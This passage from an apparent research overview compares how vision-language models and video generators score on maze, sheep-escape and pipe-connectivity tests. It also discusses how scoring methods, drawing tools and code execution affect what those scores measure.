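|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3% | 42.0% | 59.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.7% | 14.7% | 56.7% | 4.0% |
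| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 56.0% | 28.7% |
| People | 98.3% | not tested | 96.3% | not tested |

The human scores come from trained annotators working on an earlier release of the tests, so they measure careful performance rather than what people see at a glance. The comparison also leaves out Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4.

GPT-6 Astra matches people on the easy mazes, which disproves any general claim that vision-language models can't judge connectivity. It scores well above chance on the hard mazes but loses track of many long routes.

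That score may understate what the model could do with longer replies, because Ge and colleagues limited each one to 2,048 tokens. In Rodríguez Salgado's test, GPT-5.5 at medium effort used about 2,170 tokens for each maze it solved, and those mazes were mostly much smaller. A model that writes out its search could easily run out of tokens on a route of 110 moves.

The hard mazes come close to the one-pixel test, because one wall can decide the answer and half of the questions ask which walls would decide it. A stricter test would show the model both versions of each maze and count a success only if it got both right. It could also score the model separately on walls that don't affect the answer.

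The sheep results need more careful interpretation. The hard scenes are on average less crowded than the easy ones, but 117 of the 150 hard questions ask for a complete list of escaping sheep, compared with 45 of the easy ones. Some of the easy score may also come from guessing plausible numbers without using the image. In a separate control, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 61% of sheep questions right with the picture and 56% without it.

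Models also have to use connectivity when they act. In one of the planning tasks, the model rotates pieces of pipe on a 5 by 5 board until all of them connect to a source. GPT-6 Astra completed 99.3% of the easy boards but only 10% of the hard ones, which need at least 40 rotations and include pieces whose two channels cross without joining.

### Drawings and videos as marks on paper

People often solve mazes by drawing on them. Ge and colleagues similarly let three models use an image generator, GPT-Image-2, to draw what a scene would look like after a step. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on mazes rose from 22% to 62%, but GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 15% to 12%, and the open-weight model InternVL3.5's fell from 15% to 13%. Drawing helps only if the solver can decide what to draw and use the result.

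Video generators can draw the whole solution, for example by moving a dot through the maze. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) argues that video suits spatial problems better than text because each frame continues from the one before. Newman and colleagues report that generating several candidate videos improves reliability by 10% to 20%.

The scoring method matters because a video can end in the right place after breaking the rules. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* counts an attempt by Google's Veo 3 as successful only if the moving dot reaches the goal without passing through a wall and the goal stays in place. *MMGR* (2025) separately records whether the maze changed, whether the path crossed a wall and whether it reached the target. Scoring can also be too strict. Newman and colleagues point out that requiring an exact match with one stored route penalises videos that find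 another valid route.

Ge and colleagues checked 1,890 videos of three other puzzles, including the pipes. No generator ended with a solved state in more than 35.2% of its videos of any puzzle, and no video showed only legal states and moves throughout. In some, ropes passed through each other or openings appeared where there had been none. Because a generator can produce a connected network by changing the pieces, a solved final state doesn't show that it can identify which pieces were connected.

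*Thinking in Frames* (2026) tested a video model on unfamiliar maze shapes. The model's maze training used only grids with horizontal and vertical moves, but on irregular mazes it could still draw diagonal paths that avoided the walls, although it succeeded less often than on grids. Most of the insideness networks did worse on a new family of curves, but the video model started with far more general training.

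### Answers from code

A model that can run code could avoid most of these difficulties. It could write a short program that reads the wall pixels from the image file and runs flood fill, which is exact for a maze of any size. Ge and colleagues used this kind of search to produce their answer key.

If a model used a program to read the maze image and search for a path, a perfect score would show that the model knows which procedure answers the question, but not that it can see whether two points are connected. If the model instead copied the maze into a grid by eye and ran flood fill on the copy, the score would mostly measure how accurately it had copied the walls.

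A model that uses code still has to understand the question. Its program has to treat diagonal contacts correctly and account for the passage left by a wall that covers half an edge. A useful test would report separate scores on the same images for immediate answers, answers after reasoning in words, and answers with code. A combined score would make a model with a good programming tool appear to have good visual perception. Rodríguez Salgado's study covers only immediate answers and answers after reasoning because it disabled tools.

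### From small networks to current models

The limits on receptive field and depth apply to a current model only within a single pass, and a language model makes another pass for each token it writes. Its fixed number of layers may limit what it can process at once, but doesn't limit what it can work out over thousands of tokens. The jump from 15 to 96 solved mazes fits this explanation.

Large models also need to be tested for substitutes, since the text of a question predicted many of the answers about sheep. The specific substitutes found in small networks can't be assumed in large models, and the percolation experiments are not evidence that GPT-6 Astra counts filled pixels. In large models as in small ones, success on one family of images doesn't reliably predict success on others, as the results on tight spirals showed.

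A current model provides some support for the idea that some tasks are hard to learn because no small part of the image is informative. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on several of their tasks. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 80% on questions about knots, but on mazes it started at 9% and never rose above 14%. They attribute the difference to visual patterns that recur across knot images, whereas a maze requires tracing connections across the whole scene. This is one small model, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

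The weakest inference is that a model that gives a wrong answer about an image has no rule for connectivity. A small network trained on clean drawings receives every pixel exactly, so misreading the image can't explain its failure. But Claude Opus 4.7 solved nearly three times as many mazes when it received the same walls as text, so most of its failures on images came from misreading the walls rather than from misjudging what they connect.
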